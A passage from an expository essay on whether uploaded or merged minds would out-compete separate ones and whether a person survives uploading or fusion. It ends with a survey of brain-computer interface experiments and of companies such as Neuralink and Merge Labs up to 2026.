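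A few willing uploads are enough to start this process, and it changes which values are common. Uploads who accept low pay and don't mind being copied multiply. So do those who regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than getting drunk at a party and forgetting it. Hanson's uploads remain separate minds, however, and he mentioned merging copies only as a possible end to the upload era.

Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a message to a mailing list, asked why uploads would stay separate. He compared a society to the crew of an airliner. When flight control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots hear it and begin adjusting before the captain has finished replying. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it. The crew processes information as one system, limited mainly by the speed of speech. Uploads could connect as closely as the parts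 of a brain and would work faster, so Sotala expected joined uploads to outcompete those who stayed separate and dominate the economy. Families of copies would have a head start, because a method that joins two of them should work for the rest, and each can trust the others as much as itself.

The cockpit example also shows the value of keeping minds separate. The co-pilot can supply the missing word only because he was listening independently. If the crew shared a single stream of attention, they might all miss the word, just as viewers can miss the man in the gorilla suit.

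Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described another kind of union, the superorganism, a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Suppose Ana's employer saves a copy of her at the best moment of her week, when she is rested and interested. Whenever a short job comes in, the employer runs a duplicate of the saved copy, takes the result and deletes the duplicate. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. A superorganism could also try out training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. It could keep its members loyal by replacing them before experience changed their values.

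Ordinary uploads would refuse to live like this, so superorganisms would have an advantage over them. But a superorganism's members remain many separate minds, even though they share one set of aims. They do not need to share thoughts or memories, and each loses most of what it experienced when it is deleted. Shulman's argument therefore supports the view that competition favours shared aims and a willingness to die, but gives little support to the view that competition favours linking minds.

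### A small advantage, compounded

A simple example shows how merging might spread. Suppose an upload costs 100 credits a week to run, a new copy costs another 100 to set up, and uploads spend whatever they have left on copies. Uploads that stay separate earn 102 credits a week, while those willing to join minds work slightly better together and earn 103. The separate uploads therefore grow in number by 2 per cent a week and the joined ones by 3 per cent.

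If 10 uploads out of 1,000 are willing to join at the start, their share grows as follows:

| Time | Joined uploads as a share of all uploads |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| About 9 years | 50% |
| About 13 years | 90% |

So far the separate uploads are growing in number, but wages fall as copies multiply. If everyone's pay drops by 2.5 credits, the joined uploads earn 100.5 and continue to grow in number. The separate ones earn 99.5, can't cover their costs and begin to die out, although they are only about 1 per cent less productive.

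In a more dramatic example from Sotala and Valpola, the best worker in a field is 0.1 per cent better than the next best and doesn't mind being copied. Every employer might then choose copies of him, and he could end up with millions of times as many copies as his rival. In the simple model above, a group with an advantage that small would take about 88 years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. The results differ because Sotala and Valpola assume that employers can identify the best worker exactly and have no reason to hire anyone else.

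The result also depends on joining being cheap. If running the connection and guarding it against attack costs each joined upload one credit a week, the advantage disappears.

The argument applies mainly to uploads. Ana could become a better-paid lawyer by linking her exocortex to Ben's, but as long as most of her mind is in a living brain, she can't spend the extra money on copies of herself. Sotala and Valpola similarly point out that a top lawyer today may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three. They also expected exocortices to arrive before uploading, so for some time people might be able to merge without much evolutionary pressure to do so.

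Hanson's starting point looks doubtful now too. Nobody has uploaded a person, but AI already does a good deal of paid work. If AI can do contract law more cheaply than an upload, uploads won't earn enough from it to multiply, whether they are joined or separate.

### What might keep minds apart

Hanson made the best objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, where he argued that uploads could get most of the benefits of a superorganism from property rights, contracts and trade. A copy could agree before it existed to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself financially. Sharing values also has drawbacks, and both evolution and human organisations achieve it much better on a small scale than on a large one. Nations, for example, rarely have the common purpose that a firm may have. Hanson accepted that many copies of one well-trained worker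 would find it a little easier to cooperate, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

He added that when copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. The version that is best on average may be worse at each job than its specialist. The same difficulty applies to the shared memory of an exocortex. In the example above, if Ana and Ben can earn the extra credit by signing a good contract, competition will favour contracts.

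Sotala and Valpola list several barriers to merging. One is that two minds may find they agree only roughly, like two communists who merge, study the subject properly and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Minds with different but compatible aims might still merge as a kind of alliance, as someone devoted to Finland's economic interests might with someone devoted to Sweden's. Once merged, neither could betray the deal, which no contract can guarantee. This protection against betrayal is probably the strongest answer to Hanson, though it applies only where a betrayal would be very damaging and no court could punish it.

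Privacy is another barrier. Ana may be happy for Ben to know everything about her, but she also knows the secrets of clients and friends who haven't agreed to share them. Sabotage would be worse. An enemy could deliberately build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group, which would have little protection once it had opened its memory to the newcomer. Families of copies run less risk from strangers, but a flaw that harms one copy is likely to harm them all.

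Governments could also forbid or restrict merging, because people might feel forced to merge to keep their jobs, and courts would have to decide whether Ana is bound by a contract that a merged Ana and Ben signed before they separated. Shulman doubted that national laws would last. If uploads made an economy double every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that didn't. He compared two states that could each destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of their own population in the retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the dead from saved copies, so it might be willing to strike.

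He concluded that only a single world authority could stop the competition, and that superorganisms might help to create one. Two rival states could form joint teams of inspectors, restore them regularly from saved copies so that they kept no secrets, and have them check compliance with a treaty. The same inspectors could enforce a democratic constitution or a permanent dictatorship. In a later essay, *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala doubted that any such authority would succeed. He listed separate minds among the things that competition could eliminate, and compared this loss to an experiment in which a virus's genetic material, given everything it needed to copy itself, shrank from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations. But the genetic material only had to reproduce, whereas uploads would have to earn a living by doing things that other people wanted, and some clients might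 prefer a lawyer who has never shared her memory with the other side's lawyer.

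## Would a person survive being uploaded or merged?

Competition could fill the world with merged minds even if none of the people who joined them survived. Before Ana agreed to upload, or to join her mind to Ben's, she would want to know whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be her. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, treats these questions separately because answering one does not settle the other. If he had a molecule-for-molecule twin and somebody killed him but not the twin, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but Chalmers would be dead.

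### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Like Moravec's surgery, Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious relies on gradual replacement.

1. Suppose a computer element can reproduce exactly how a neuron responds to its inputs, and that the same goes for anything else in the brain that matters.
2. Tiny devices replace Ana's neurons one by one. Each new element affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so Ana behaves as before and still says she is conscious.
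3. Her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade away or remain.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, a single replacement is responsible. Split that replacement into ten smaller ones and ask again. In the end, either consciousness fades over several steps after all, or one neuron or part of a neuron makes the difference between full consciousness and none, which is very hard to believe.
5. If it fades, there is a stage at which Ana sees only in black and white, say, but believes she sees colours. She would be badly out of touch with her own experience even though her brain was working perfectly.
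6. Most plausibly, then, her consciousness remains throughout, and the final Ana, who runs entirely on a computer, is conscious too.

The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, because people can be wrong about what they perceive. The split-brain patient DDC often felt sure of his answers when he was only guessing. But surgery had separated the two halves of his brain and tests revealed the problem, whereas no test would find anything wrong with Ana. Chalmers does not claim to have proved that she would stay conscious, and he accepts that gradual replacement might conceivably turn everyone into zombies, beings who act like people but experience nothing.

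He also predicts that few people will take this possibility seriously once their own friends and relatives are partly uploaded and behaving normally. He is probably right, but their confidence would not be evidence against it. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition still be enthusiastic. An emulation of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation.

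### Neurons that do more than signal

In his prize-winning 2025 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects Chalmers's first step. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism. A perfect silicon replacement would therefore need a metabolism too, and Seth thinks silicon is unsuitable for that. If nobody can replace even one neuron perfectly, the later steps of the argument don't follow.

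But the replacement may not have to be perfect. Neurons die and misfire every day while Ana stays conscious, so a substitute whose errors were no larger than this normal noise might be good enough. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) makes a similar point about weather. Small rounding errors soon ruin a forecast, but computers can still model how hurricanes form and how large they grow. A model of Ana's brain might likewise fail to predict what she would say next Tuesday and still capture whatever makes her conscious.

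In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. He thinks the brain's main function is to keep the body alive by predicting and correcting its condition, and that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from these predictions. The process extends down to each cell, which has to keep rebuilding itself. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for this view and that most of his colleagues disagree. He also allows that analogue computers or synthetic biology might produce consciousness even if ordinary computers cannot.

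He adds that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees, but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, so the rainstorm example supports neither view.

Seth also sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to upload. If only a very detailed model of the brain will do, then something other than computation probably matters, and the model will no more contain a person than a simulated storm contains hail. But people may want the detail only because they don't know which features of the brain matter, just as somebody copying a text in an unknown script has to copy every blot because they can't tell which marks are letters.

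### Consciousness in the wiring

Integrated information theory also implies that an upload on an ordinary computer would experience almost nothing, but for reasons unrelated to life. Its measure, Φ (phi), describes how much a system's physical parts together constrain the system's own past and future states, beyond what the parts do separately. According to the theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any larger or smaller system that overlaps with it.

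Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply this test to the physical computer and ignore the program. They argue that a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space around the machine, and that a simulated brain is no more real than the simulated star. Each transistor in a digital chip connects to only a few others, so they suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the idea with three small networks that step through the same eight states in response to the same inputs but differ in Φ. Different hardware might avoid the problem. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious as people are.

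For Chalmers, it makes no difference whether the new parts sit in Ana's skull or run on a distant computer that exchanges radio signals with her brain. But if consciousness depends on Φ, chips wired like neurons might keep her conscious, while moving the computation to a data centre would make her experience fade even as she insisted that nothing had changed. Tononi and Koch therefore have to accept this outcome, which Chalmers finds implausible.

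The theory also predicts when two minds would merge. When Ana and Ben talk, they form a larger system, but its Φ is far lower than that of either brain, so each of them has an experience and the larger system has none. In a toy example from Tononi and Koch, five small systems each have a Φ of 0.19 and the whole they form has only 0.03, so only the five would be conscious. If a connection between Ana's and Ben's brains raised the Φ of the whole above that of each brain, a single experience would replace their two separate ones, which would explain the threshold Koch expected when he imagined joining his brain to Egnor's. Two living brains could therefore become one conscious mind, but if Ana and Ben uploaded to an ordinary computer and merged there, the result would experience next to nothing.

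Klatzmann and Doerig object that no experiment could support some of these claims. If a chip replaced part of a patient's brain and processed information exactly as the tissue did, the patient's reports would stay the same, and all tests of consciousness ultimately rely on reports or other behaviour. Researchers have already used electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex to produce simple visual experiences, and they know this only because the patient described them. Anyone who thinks biology matters for consciousness regardless of what it does would have to wonder whether the patient experienced anything.

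A biological naturalist can avoid this objection by claiming that living tissue processes information in a way chips cannot. But then they have to say which process matters and show that consciousness changes with it. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence of that so far.

Their objection also leaves Chalmers without a test of whether Ana stayed conscious. If her reports would be the same either way, they can't confirm that she did.

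### Shevlin and Suleyman on conscious machines

Experts have estimated how likely machine consciousness is, even though there is no test for it. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 experts gave a median probability of 90 per cent that a computer system could in principle have experiences. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey in which 25 per cent of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years, and 70 per cent by 2100.

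In November 2026, Fortune printed opposing views on AI consciousness. Henry Shevlin, the in-house philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks evidence of sophisticated cognition, and potentially consciousness, in AI systems is growing quickly. He expects a large share of researchers, perhaps most, to regard these systems as "serious consciousness candidates" relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish.

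Suleyman is partly making a recommendation, since he would not need to insist that machines stay unconscious if they could never be conscious. In an earlier essay, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Suleyman worried mainly that people would believe in an illusion of consciousness and campaign for AI rights. He wanted companies to build AI for people, "not to be a digital person". An upload is meant to be a digital person, so his reasons for caution might apply to uploads even if they were conscious.

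Shevlin, in *Consciousness, machines, and moral status*, argues that the science of consciousness has no clear criteria for settling whether an AI is conscious, and that changes in public attitudes as people grow closer to AI will probably settle it, if anything does. The answer would matter to anyone merging with an AI, because they would be adding a tool to their mind if the AI has no experiences, but joining somebody else, who might not want to merge, if it does.

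### Three ways to upload

Even if uploads are conscious, Ana's upload might not be Ana. That may depend on how she is uploaded. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze her brain, record it slice by slice and run the resulting model. Non-destructive uploading makes the model and leaves her alive. Gradual uploading replaces her brain a little at a time.

Chalmers uses non-destructive uploading to cast doubt on whether a person would survive destructive uploading. After a non-destructive upload of Dave, there are two beings, the biological original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave). It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions because he is Dave. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

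The third method suggests the opposite. If surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with silicon, he is surely still Dave. They repeat this every month until, after 100 months, his whole brain is silicon. If no single step ended his life, Dave has survived. Chalmers then imagines the process taking hours, minutes and finally seconds, and asks why replacing the whole brain at once should be any different.

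These arguments can't both be sound. Some philosophers say a person survives as their closest continuer, so DigiDave is Dave only when there is no BioDave. But then Dave's survival as an upload could depend on whether a technician destroyed his old brain. Others say the intermediate stages of gradual uploading are essential to survival. A ship can survive the slow replacement of all its planks, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading.

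Philosophers' answers usually depend on what they think survival requires. On a psychological view, it requires the right continuity of memories, intentions and character. All three methods can preserve this, though copying leaves two people with an equal claim to be Ana. On a biological view, Ana survives only as long as her brain or organism does, so copying leaves her unharmed, destructive uploading kills her, and gradual uploading kills her at some point that may be impossible to identify.

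In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and rebuilds them elsewhere from new matter, though it didn't mention uploading. Overall, 38 per cent thought the traveller would survive and 31 per cent thought the traveller would die. Among supporters of the psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent chose death. Among supporters of the biological view, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent chose death.

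### No further fact

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that most people on both sides wrongly assumed that whether a future person is Ana must be a deep fact, beyond all the physical and psychological connections between Ana and that person. He compared people to political parties. When a party splits into two rivals, someone who knows everything its members did has no further fact to learn about which one is the original.

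He also imagined surgeons moving each half of his brain into a separate new body. He could not be the same person as both of the people who woke up, since they would be two different people. But each would be connected to him in every way that matters in ordinary survival, so he thought it would be absurd to count this double success as death. He concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause, rather than identity. On this view, a good upload of Ana would be about as good for her as ordinary survival.

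This is hard to accept when the original is still alive. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, described a scanner that makes a replica of him but leaves him with a short time to live. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. On his own theory, Parfit should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, but he admitted he would find it hard to believe. In the earlier book, he compared such doubts to the fear he felt at the top of a skyscraper when he knew the window was perfectly safe.

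### Can a mind be copied at all?

Aaronson doubted that minds could be copied, in the same essay in which he imagined an AI hive mind. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum events in Ana's brain can grow until they change which neurons fire, and if such details are part of what makes her Ana, no scanner could record everything that matters without disturbing it. Her upload would then be an imitation, so the question of which of two perfect copies was the real Ana would not arise. Quantum physics does allow a state to be moved elsewhere if the original is destroyed, so it might still be possible to move Ana without copying her.

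Aaronson offered this only as a possibility. The rule against copying is well established, but such fine details probably don't matter to who Ana is. A fever or a cup of coffee must change her brain far more than losing those details would, and she is still Ana afterwards. If the details do matter, researchers could not practise a merger on perfect copies of her and Ben, and Hanson's lawyer could sell only imitations of herself, though these might satisfy her clients.

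Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. Ana would then survive in every copy of her mind. But this kind of survival would be little comfort to her because, as Parfit had pointed out, an abstract type of person can no more love someone than the number nine can, and would in a sense outlast the universe.

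### Schneider on too much enhancement

Enhancement could also end Ana's existence, even without any copying. Schneider challenges the idea, which she attributes to Kurzweil and other advocates, that a person is a pattern of information processing. Enhancement changes the pattern, so anyone who believes this has to say how much change a person can survive, and Schneider sees no principled place to draw the line. People who enhance themselves could cross it without knowing, and in a passage from her Nautilus essay that Fortune reprinted, she warned that each of them may "end their life in the process".

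This is a good objection to anyone who says that Ana survives because her pattern does and then promises to multiply her intelligence a millionfold. It is weaker as evidence that she would die. Growing up also changes a person enormously, with no clear line between child and adult, and few people think it kills the child. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. Parfit's followers would add that in the middle cases there is no hidden point at which one person ends and another begins.

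### When a Socialist and a Conservative become one

Uploading at least aims to preserve the whole person, but fusing two people who disagree can't preserve both of them whole. Parfit imagined two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. One person wakes up and seems to remember both lives. In his example, Parfit loves the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, while the other loves the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The new person can easily do both, since the cities are close.

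Other traits conflict. Parfit supposes that he loves Wagner and always votes Socialist, while the other person hates Wagner and always votes Conservative. Opposing desires of equal strength cancel out, and if one is stronger, it survives in a weakened form. The result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". Parfit says this is neither of the original people, but he denies that each must therefore regard fusion as death. Its value to each depends on how closely he is connected to the new person and on whether he likes that person's features. For Parfit, fusion may be nearly as bad as death if Socialism and Wagner are all that give his life meaning, but it may be better than ordinary survival if it only removes faults and adds virtues.

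The Socialist and the Conservative have made a fair bargain, but both have lost by it. Each might have preferred to live on as the other's opponent rather than as someone who doesn't care about politics.

But opposing convictions probably wouldn't cancel out like numbers. The new person would remember the strike that made one of the original people a Socialist and the failed state factory that made the other a Conservative, and could think about both. They might change their mind several times, find a third position or decide that one side was right all along. They might also feel delight and disgust at once when an opera begins. The outcome would depend on how the mind handled conflict, which Parfit's rule leaves out. In 1987 he agreed that the case "raises many doubts" and said this was why he had given it little more than a glance.

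He also assumed that no memories need be lost. *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) explains why preserving them all is difficult even when merging two copies of one mind. A new memory changes connections throughout a network, and the meaning of those changes depends on the network's earlier state. As the copies have different experiences, a memory from one stops fitting the other. One could instead record the signals from Ana's senses and play them to Ben, but he would then feel the cold lake as himself, not as Ana.

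If Parfit's rule did hold, unequal partners would fare very differently. If Ana fused with an AI whose aims were opposed to hers and a thousand times as strong, the AI's aims would lose a thousandth of their strength and hers would disappear. In a fusion of a million people, the new mind might remember every day of Ana's life, but those days would make up only about a millionth of its memories. She would seem to have survived if we counted her memories, but she would have almost no influence on what the new mind did next.

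| What survival requires | Uploading alone | Becoming a single mind |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Ana survives if the upload is conscious and faithful, though two copies can't both be her | Her memories may continue, but her aims may not, and the result can't be both Ana and Ben |
| A living brain or organism | Ana dies with her brain, however good the upload | Joined living brains could leave both people alive with one mind between them, but uploads that merge had already lost them |
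| No further fact to settle | A good upload is about as good as ordinary survival | The result is neither person, and may be better or worse than ordinary survival |

Parfit also imagined people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, much as Kurzweil expected machines to join and separate. Each person would live for only half a year. The word "I" would cover such a short time that they would need other ways to talk about their past and future.

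### Growing slowly enough to understand the next step

In 2012 Goertzel proposed keeping a mind's growth gradual enough for each stage to understand the next. Ana could then understand each change before it happened and decide whether she wanted it. If the change involved Ben, she could find out beforehand which of her convictions it might remove.

This makes each step safer but doesn't guarantee anything about the final result. Parfit described a woman called Eve who reproduces by dividing, as do her descendants. Each of them remembers most of her predecessor's life, but the fiftieth, Quinquagesima, may have nothing distinctive in common with Eve. She still knows how to swim, but she has none of Eve's memories or ambitions. A mind that grew by Goertzel's rule could end up just as different from Ana, even though every stage had understood and welcomed the next.

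Following the rule also takes time, and uploads in a competitive economy might not have much to spare. An upload that stopped to understand each improvement would earn less than one that accepted improvements without examining them, and even a small gap in earnings could eventually drive the more careful upload out of business.

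## Brain-computer interfaces as a route to merging, 2013 to 2026

Uploading is still hypothetical, but surgeons already connect living brains to computers. Ana could get a brain-computer interface without first deciding whether a copy of her would be her. The companies that make these implants mostly treat people who can't move or speak, but several of their founders hope later devices will join human minds with AI.

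### Reading a movement, a word or a thought

Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known implant. A robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the patient's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, which fire in different patterns when the patient tries to move an arm in different directions, even if the arm is paralysed. To train the software, the patient might watch a cursor cross a screen and imagine moving it. The software learns which pattern goes with which movement, and can then infer the patient's intended movement from a new pattern.

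Speech implants work in much the same way. The patient tries to say sentences shown on a screen, and the software learns which brain activity goes with which sounds. In both cases the engineers know the right answer during training, because they chose the sentence or the cursor's path. They have no right answer to train on for a thought like Ana's memory of her cold lake, and patterns learned from her brain would not fit Ben's.

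A brain signal may also represent something the person never meant to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word can be active in the language system while still only one of several candidates, and that people prepare movements and then cancel them. Jiang counts a decoded signal as communication only when the person has selected, recognised and authorised it.

Interfaces can also write to the brain by making neurons fire, usually with small electric currents. One of the best results so far comes from Science Corporation's retinal implant, Prima. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, explained how it works in a 2025 interview, *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*. The chip, two millimetres across, sits under the retina of someone whose light-sensitive cells have died. Glasses with a camera project an infrared image onto the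 chip, and each of its pixels stimulates the next layer of cells. According to Hodak in Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness*, the average patient in the trial went from reading no letters on an eye chart to reading the fifth line.

The chip works because it feeds in a picture before the retina has processed it. The eye then compresses the signals from about 100 million cells into about 1.5 million nerve fibres. A device that stimulated those fibres would have to supply already compressed signals, and Hodak says nobody knows how to encode them. Stimulating the visual cortex, further along the visual pathway, produces flashes of light but no structured picture. Writing information into the brain therefore seems to get harder as the target gets further from the senses, which suggests that a memory of a quarrel would be harder still to write.

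### Brain-to-brain experiments

Researchers have passed simple signals from one brain to another. In *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (2013), Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues connected the brains of pairs of rats. A light showed the first rat which of two levers to press. Electrodes recorded its motor cortex as it pressed, and a computer turned the activity into electrical pulses in the motor cortex of a second rat, which had no light to guide it. The second rat had already learned that a train of pulses meant one lever and a single pulse meant the other. If it chose correctly, both rats got a reward.

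The second rats were right in 64 per cent of trials, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. They did about as well, at 62 per cent, when the first rat was feeling the width of a gap with its whiskers. The score did not change when the first rat was in Brazil and the second in North Carolina, but it fell to chance when the cable was unplugged.

A choice between two equally likely levers carries at most one bit. If the second rat chooses correctly with probability p, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the rat receives 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits per trial. At 64 per cent accuracy that is about 0.06 bits, or one bit every seventeen trials or so. The second rats took nearly fourteen seconds to respond in each trial, so receiving one bit took almost four minutes.

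Pais-Vieira and colleagues argued that the two brains had formed a more complex system. When the second rat made a mistake, the first lost its extra reward, and its brain signals became clearer on the next trial. But animals whose rewards depend on each other adjust to each other whether or not their brains are connected. The second rat could also have learned just as much from a beep for one lever and silence for the other.

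In 2015, part of the same team combined brain signals from up to three monkeys (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*). Each monkey was in a separate room with a screen showing a virtual arm. The arm had to reach a target in three dimensions, but each monkey saw and controlled only two, and a computer combined their signals. Over eleven sessions, the group's success rate rose from 20 to 78 per cent. In a two-monkey version, one animal controlled left and right while the other controlled up and down. Over three weeks, each brain's activity came to represent mainly the direction it controlled.

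These monkeys achieved much more than the rats, but no information passed directly from brain to brain. The computer recorded every monkey's brain activity but sent no signals into their brains, so they coordinated by watching the same arm. Their success is evidence that a machine can combine the work of several brains while the minds remain separate.

The first direct network of three human brains was non-invasive. In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues had five groups of three people play a game like Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block had to turn to fill a gap. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and scalp electrodes detected which one. The third player, the receiver, could not see the gap. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head made them see a flash for "rotate" but not for "don't rotate". The receiver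 then decided, also by looking at a light, and the senders had a chance to correct the choice.

The groups got 81 per cent of the blocks right, or 13 out of 16. The team programmed the software to reverse one sender's answers in ten of the sixteen trials, and the receivers learned to trust the other sender. The reliable sender passed about 0.34 bits per decision and the unreliable one about 0.05. With so few trials, this measure tends to be too high, by about 0.045 bits according to the team's estimate, so the unreliable sender may have conveyed almost no information.

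The receiver saw a flash and knew what it meant because somebody had explained the rules. The flash carried none of the sender's experience of the game. Ana and Ben could exchange far more over the telephone, because even the more elaborate experiments still transferred only binary information, as *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a 2021 review, noted.

### What implants can do in 2026

Links between one brain and a computer have advanced much faster. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported in January that 21 people had joined Neuralink's trials. Seven Neuralink patients had surgery in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the company counted more than 30 participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer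 Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink calls it the first such trial in the United States for an implantable brain-computer interface.

Patients use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. In January, Neuralink reported a typing speed of 40 words a minute, according to the technology website Live in the Future. Myle describes another Neuralink trial in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. In that trial, software converts words a patient imagines saying into audible speech, in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

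These speeds are easier to compare in bits per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries about one bit. At five characters a word, 40 words a minute comes to 3.3 bits per second. The table converts the other typing and speech rates the same way. The figures don't account for errors, which would lower them.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant decoding intended handwriting, 90 characters a minute (2021) | 1.5 |
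| Typing with a Neuralink implant, 40 words a minute (2026) | 3.3 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, 62 words a minute (2023) | 5.2 |
| Skilled typist, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Comfortable narration in English, 160 words a minute | 13 |

For someone who can't speak or move, three bits per second can restore conversation and work. Ana can already type, so that speed gives her no reason to have surgery. Her reaction time might improve, because the signal wouldn't have to travel to her hand, but Hodak puts the gain at only tens of milliseconds.

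### A century of doublings

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the corpus callosum has at least 200 million fibres. The electrode count would have to double about 17.6 times to match the fibre count. Surgeons first gave a paralysed person a 96-electrode implant in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received his in 2024. The count therefore doubled 3.4 times in twenty years, or once every 5.9 years. At that rate, it would reach 200 million around 2127. To reach it by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, the count would have to double about every fourteen months.

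The wait would be about nineteen years shorter if a tenth of the fibres were enough, as the epilepsy patient with a small remnant of his callosum might suggest. But two implants are a poor basis for a trend, and a new method could progress faster than the trend predicts. Science Corporation, for example, is trying to avoid wires by placing neurons grown from stem cells on a scaffold and letting them grow connections into the brain. It aims for millions of these connections. So far it has used light to activate such neurons in mice, and trained the mice to respond by choosing left or right.

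More electrodes don't always mean better performance. Many of the threads implanted in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of his brain after surgery, leaving about 150 electrodes working. Live in the Future reports that he did better than before once engineers improved the software.

### Why the founders want a merger

Musk started Neuralink because he thought people communicate too slowly to stay relevant beside AI. In 2018 he said the company's long-term purpose was a fast connection to the brain "such that we can be symbiotic with AI", because "you just can't communicate through your fingers." In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story about Arbaugh, Vance presents Musk as believing that humans and machines will become one.

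In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", Altman argued that merging is probably the best outcome people can hope for. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should be on one team. He also thought the merger had already begun, since phones and social media influence what people do and feel.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders announced Merge Labs, a research company with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Co-founder Alex Blania told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, that an interface is "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make AI meaningful to people. He wants people to become more imaginative and understand more. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company's mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and that interfaces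 will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".

Merge Labs hopes to do this without implanting electrodes in the brain, by giving neurons proteins that make their activity visible to ultrasound. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain, whereas ultrasound can pass through almost all of it and still show details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex a tenth of a millimetre wide contains dozens of neurons, so the proteins would have to supply much of the missing detail. Most of the technology doesn't exist yet in a form doctors could use. Core Memory says that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain to deliver the proteins, and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

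Kurzweil also chose a non-surgical approach. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he became an adviser to Subsense in September. The company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles that travel into the brain, where magnetic coils in a cap would control them. It has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. Kurzweil said at the announcement that "ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain", because using a separate device slows people down.

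Hodak's aim comes closest to joining minds. He notes that the brain's two hemispheres exchange electrical pulses through the corpus callosum, yet a person has one visual field and one experience. He thinks that if engineers understood how this happens, they could attach a "third hemisphere", perhaps over a network, and "redraw the border around the brain". He considers this very possible within a decade. Like Egnor, he cites the Hogan twins, but he takes them as evidence that experience can travel through wiring.

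Hodak admits that his plan depends on "some physics that we don't understand yet". The twins are also weak support for it, since they are still two people. Hodak is more cautious about uploading than Kurzweil. He warns that it could preserve intelligence but end consciousness without anyone noticing, so he prefers to extend a living brain.

Apart from Hodak's third hemisphere, all these plans connect one person to a machine. None of the founders proposes to connect Ana to Ben.

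### Ten bits per second

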